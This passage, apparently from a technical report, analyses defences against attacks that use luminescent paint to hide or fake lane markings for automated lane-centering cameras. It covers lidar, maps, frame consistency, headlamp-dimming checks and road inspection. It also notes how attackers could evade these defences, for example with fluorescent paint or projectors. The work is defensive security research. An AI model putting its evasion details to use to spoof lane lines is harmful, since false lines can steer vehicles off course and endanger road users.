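A car can also compare its lane lines with other evidence. The lidar version of LaneATT in *Cyclops* worked well in all lighting conditions, so *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) goes too far in saying that a camera is the only sensor that can identify lane markings.

Lidar should not record the glow, so it could help most when a glowing pattern hides a real lane line from the camera but the line still reflects the laser normally. It would be less reliable against a false line, because luminescent paint may still reflect the laser more strongly than asphalt. Many cars with automated lane centering have no lidar, and adding one for this purpose would be expensive. An attacker might also target both the camera and the lidar. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, concludes that combining sensors improves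 resistance to attacks on one of them, but adaptive attacks can still bias the combined result.

A detailed map could expose a false line that every sensor detects as real. The car would have to know its position across the road to within a few tenths of a metre, since in the earlier example an error of only 0.9 metres brings the car to the lane line. Ordinary satellite positioning is not that accurate, and some systems improve it by matching detected lane lines to the map. False lines can then corrupt the car's estimate of its position as well.

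The final report of CARMEN, a research project funded by the US Department of Transportation, includes work on the reverse check, which uses lane detection to expose attacks on a vehicle's estimated position. A disagreement between map and camera therefore shows that something is wrong, but not which of them to trust. Roadworks would cause the same disagreement whenever crews moved the lines before anyone updated the map.

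Comparing successive frames is cheaper because it needs no extra sensor. *AD$^2$* (2026) proposes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between successive images and between cameras with overlapping views. This approach suits attacks that alter the video or flicker, but paint stays in one place on the road, so it moves through the images exactly as a genuine line would and appears consistently across cameras.

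*AdvSerial* (2026) gives some evidence for this limit. It tested attacks on Sparse4D-v3, an object detector that combines information over time and from several cameras. The detector filtered out attacks whose effects changed from frame to frame, but an attack with a consistent effect still worked. The experiments did not target lane lines, but the filtering should fail there for the same reason.

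Comparing the outputs of two models has a similar weakness, because a plain bright stripe could mislead both. The method may work better against a patch designed for one model, which may leave the other unaffected. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* checks whether object detection and image segmentation disagree, and needs no attacked images for training. For lanes, software could compare the detected lines with a separate estimate of the drivable area.

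*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) reached a comparable result with natural-looking changes to a scene. Every family of defence it tested looked for statistical anomalies such as fine noise, which those changes did not contain. It suggests several remedies, including checking whether a shadow agrees with the position of the sun. Such a check tests whether a feature obeys the physics of the scene, and a car could also test for an unusual physical property of glowing paint.

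A lane-detection system could also check a detected line against other traffic. If several vehicles ahead drive straight across the line, it is probably wrong. This is an inference, and the check would help least on the empty, unlit roads where a glowing line stands out most. A vehicle ahead with the same software might also follow the false line.

### Changing the headlights

Dimming the headlamps dims a beaded line at once but hardly changes a phosphorescent glow. A car could therefore tell the two apart by dimming its headlamps slightly for one camera frame and comparing that frame with the one before.

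Stam, Bechtel and Roberts (1998) claimed the basic method in *Control System to Automatically Dim Vehicle Head Lamps*, a patent for the car-parts maker Gentex. Their system compares two consecutive images taken at different headlamp brightness to tell whether a light is a reflection or comes from another vehicle. Falb (2015), in *Vehicle Imaging System and Method for Distinguishing Reflective Objects*, proposes varying the headlamps in a particular pattern. The system treats a bright object as a reflector if it follows the pattern and as a possible vehicle light if it doesn't.

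These patents concern signs, reflectors and oncoming cars. Applying the method to lane markings is an inference, and there is no known test of it on luminescent paint. The earlier formulas nevertheless predict what a camera should record. A line's contrast with the road is

C = (R_line − R_road) / R_road + G / (R_road × E)

where R_line and R_road are the retroreflectivity ratings of the line and the road, E is the headlight illuminance and G is the luminance of the glow. The first part does not contain E, so dimming the headlamps leaves the contrast of an ordinary beaded line unchanged. The second part grows as E falls. Reducing the headlamps by 20 per cent multiplies it by 1.25.

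| Line | Contrast at full output | Contrast at 80% output |
|---|---|---|
| Beaded line, 30 m or 100 m | 9 | 9 |
| Hour-old glow, 100 m | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Hour-old glow, 30 m | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Four-hour-old glow, 100 m | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Four-hour-old glow, 30 m | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Using contrast instead of raw brightness also cancels changes in the camera's exposure, which affect the line and the asphalt equally. The software would still have to align the frames, because a car at 25 m/s moves 0.83 metres in a thirtieth of a second.

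Noise limits how quickly the check can give an answer. In the earlier camera example, an hour-old glowing line at 30 metres sends about 80 photons to each pixel, 50 from reflected headlight and 30 from glow. Dimming the headlamps by a fifth removes ten photons, whereas a purely reflective stripe of the same brightness would lose 16. The difference of six is only half the random variation between the two frames, which is about 12. Software would need to average roughly 40 pixels to separate the two reliably, and about five metres of the line covers that many. Electronic noise in the camera would increase the number of pixels needed.

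At 100 metres the change in contrast is larger, but the line covers so few pixels that the check would need several pairs of frames. An early result matters because a car at 25 m/s takes four seconds to cover 100 metres but only 2.4 seconds to cover 60, slightly less than the 2.5-second reaction time used by Sato and colleagues.

A passive version of this defence would not alter the headlamps. Another patent, *Detection and categorisation of points of light with a camera*, distinguishes roadside reflectors from vehicle lights by tracking how their brightness changes over a series of images. The same method could work for lines, since a glowing line loses contrast as the car approaches and a beaded one does not. But observing this change takes nearly three seconds at 25 m/s, and by then the car may already be following the false line.

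The active check would need headlamps that can change output quickly and a camera synchronised with them. A visible flicker could annoy the driver or people in oncoming cars, so the system might run the check only when a new or doubtful line appears. Street lamps and moonlight would weaken the signal, although they also make the glow less noticeable.

The glow of phosphorescent paint cannot follow any pattern of headlamp changes, but an attacker could avoid the check by using something else. Ordinary beaded paint would pass because it reflects the headlamps' light as a real line does. Fluorescent paint excited by the headlamps would probably pass too, because its glow follows their output almost immediately. A projected line might pass if the projector could copy the headlamps' changes, though making those changes unpredictable would make copying harder. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle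 IP Network* (2024) proposes a similar defence, changing camera settings at random to detect fake video.

The check can show only that a line glows, so it would also flag an official luminescent line. Road authorities could avoid this by requiring glass beads in every approved luminescent line, so that the car could steer by the reflected light and ignore the glow. Subtracting the dimmed image from the normal one would remove the glow and leave a faint picture of what the headlamps light up. A pattern that existed only in the glow would disappear from that picture, and a detector might then find the true line again.

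### Inspection, removal and approval

Road authorities could deal with a false line without changing any car, if they find it. A daytime inspection might miss a luminescent stripe if the paint is pale or faint in sunlight. Retroreflectivity meters use their own light, and one that subtracts background light would also subtract the glow. Inspectors would therefore need to drive unlit roads after dark, preferably early in the evening.

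Cameras on survey vehicles could do part of this work. In *A Luminance-Based Lane Marking Candidate Quality Assessment*, Rathnayaka, Kim and colleagues assess markings by measures that include their contrast with the road, with road databases in mind. They aim to judge the quality of lines, but a similar survey at night could flag a stripe that is not in the authority's records. Cars that already compare lane lines with a map could also report mismatches, although roadworks would cause many false reports.

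Inspection is too slow to prevent an attack that needs to last only one night. If inspectors visit once a month and a false line can appear on any day, it stays for about 15 nights on average before they find it. A public hotline could shorten that time, since drivers can see the glow early in the night. Crews then have to remove the paint without leaving a pale scar, or the camera may still detect a line there.

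Authorities have more control over the markings they approve. Deegan and Jenkin based their recommendations for machine vision partly on measurements of road-paint samples, and a similar programme could include samples that glow. Den Otter's track test could serve as the model for a full-scale trial. The trial would have to test luminescent lines in the first minutes of darkness and in the hours after midnight, on wet and dry roads, with new and worn paint. Comparing them with ordinary lines on the same track would show whether the glow made detection better or worse.

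Such a test needs many runs to support a claim of high reliability. If the cars detect a glowing line on all of 30 independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To rule out a rate above 1 per cent, the authority would need about 300 runs without a failure for each combination of marking and conditions it wants to approve. These runs would cover only unaltered lines. To judge how easily someone could turn an approved marking into an attack, the authority would also need to test deliberately patterned lines, as Mitra and colleagues did.
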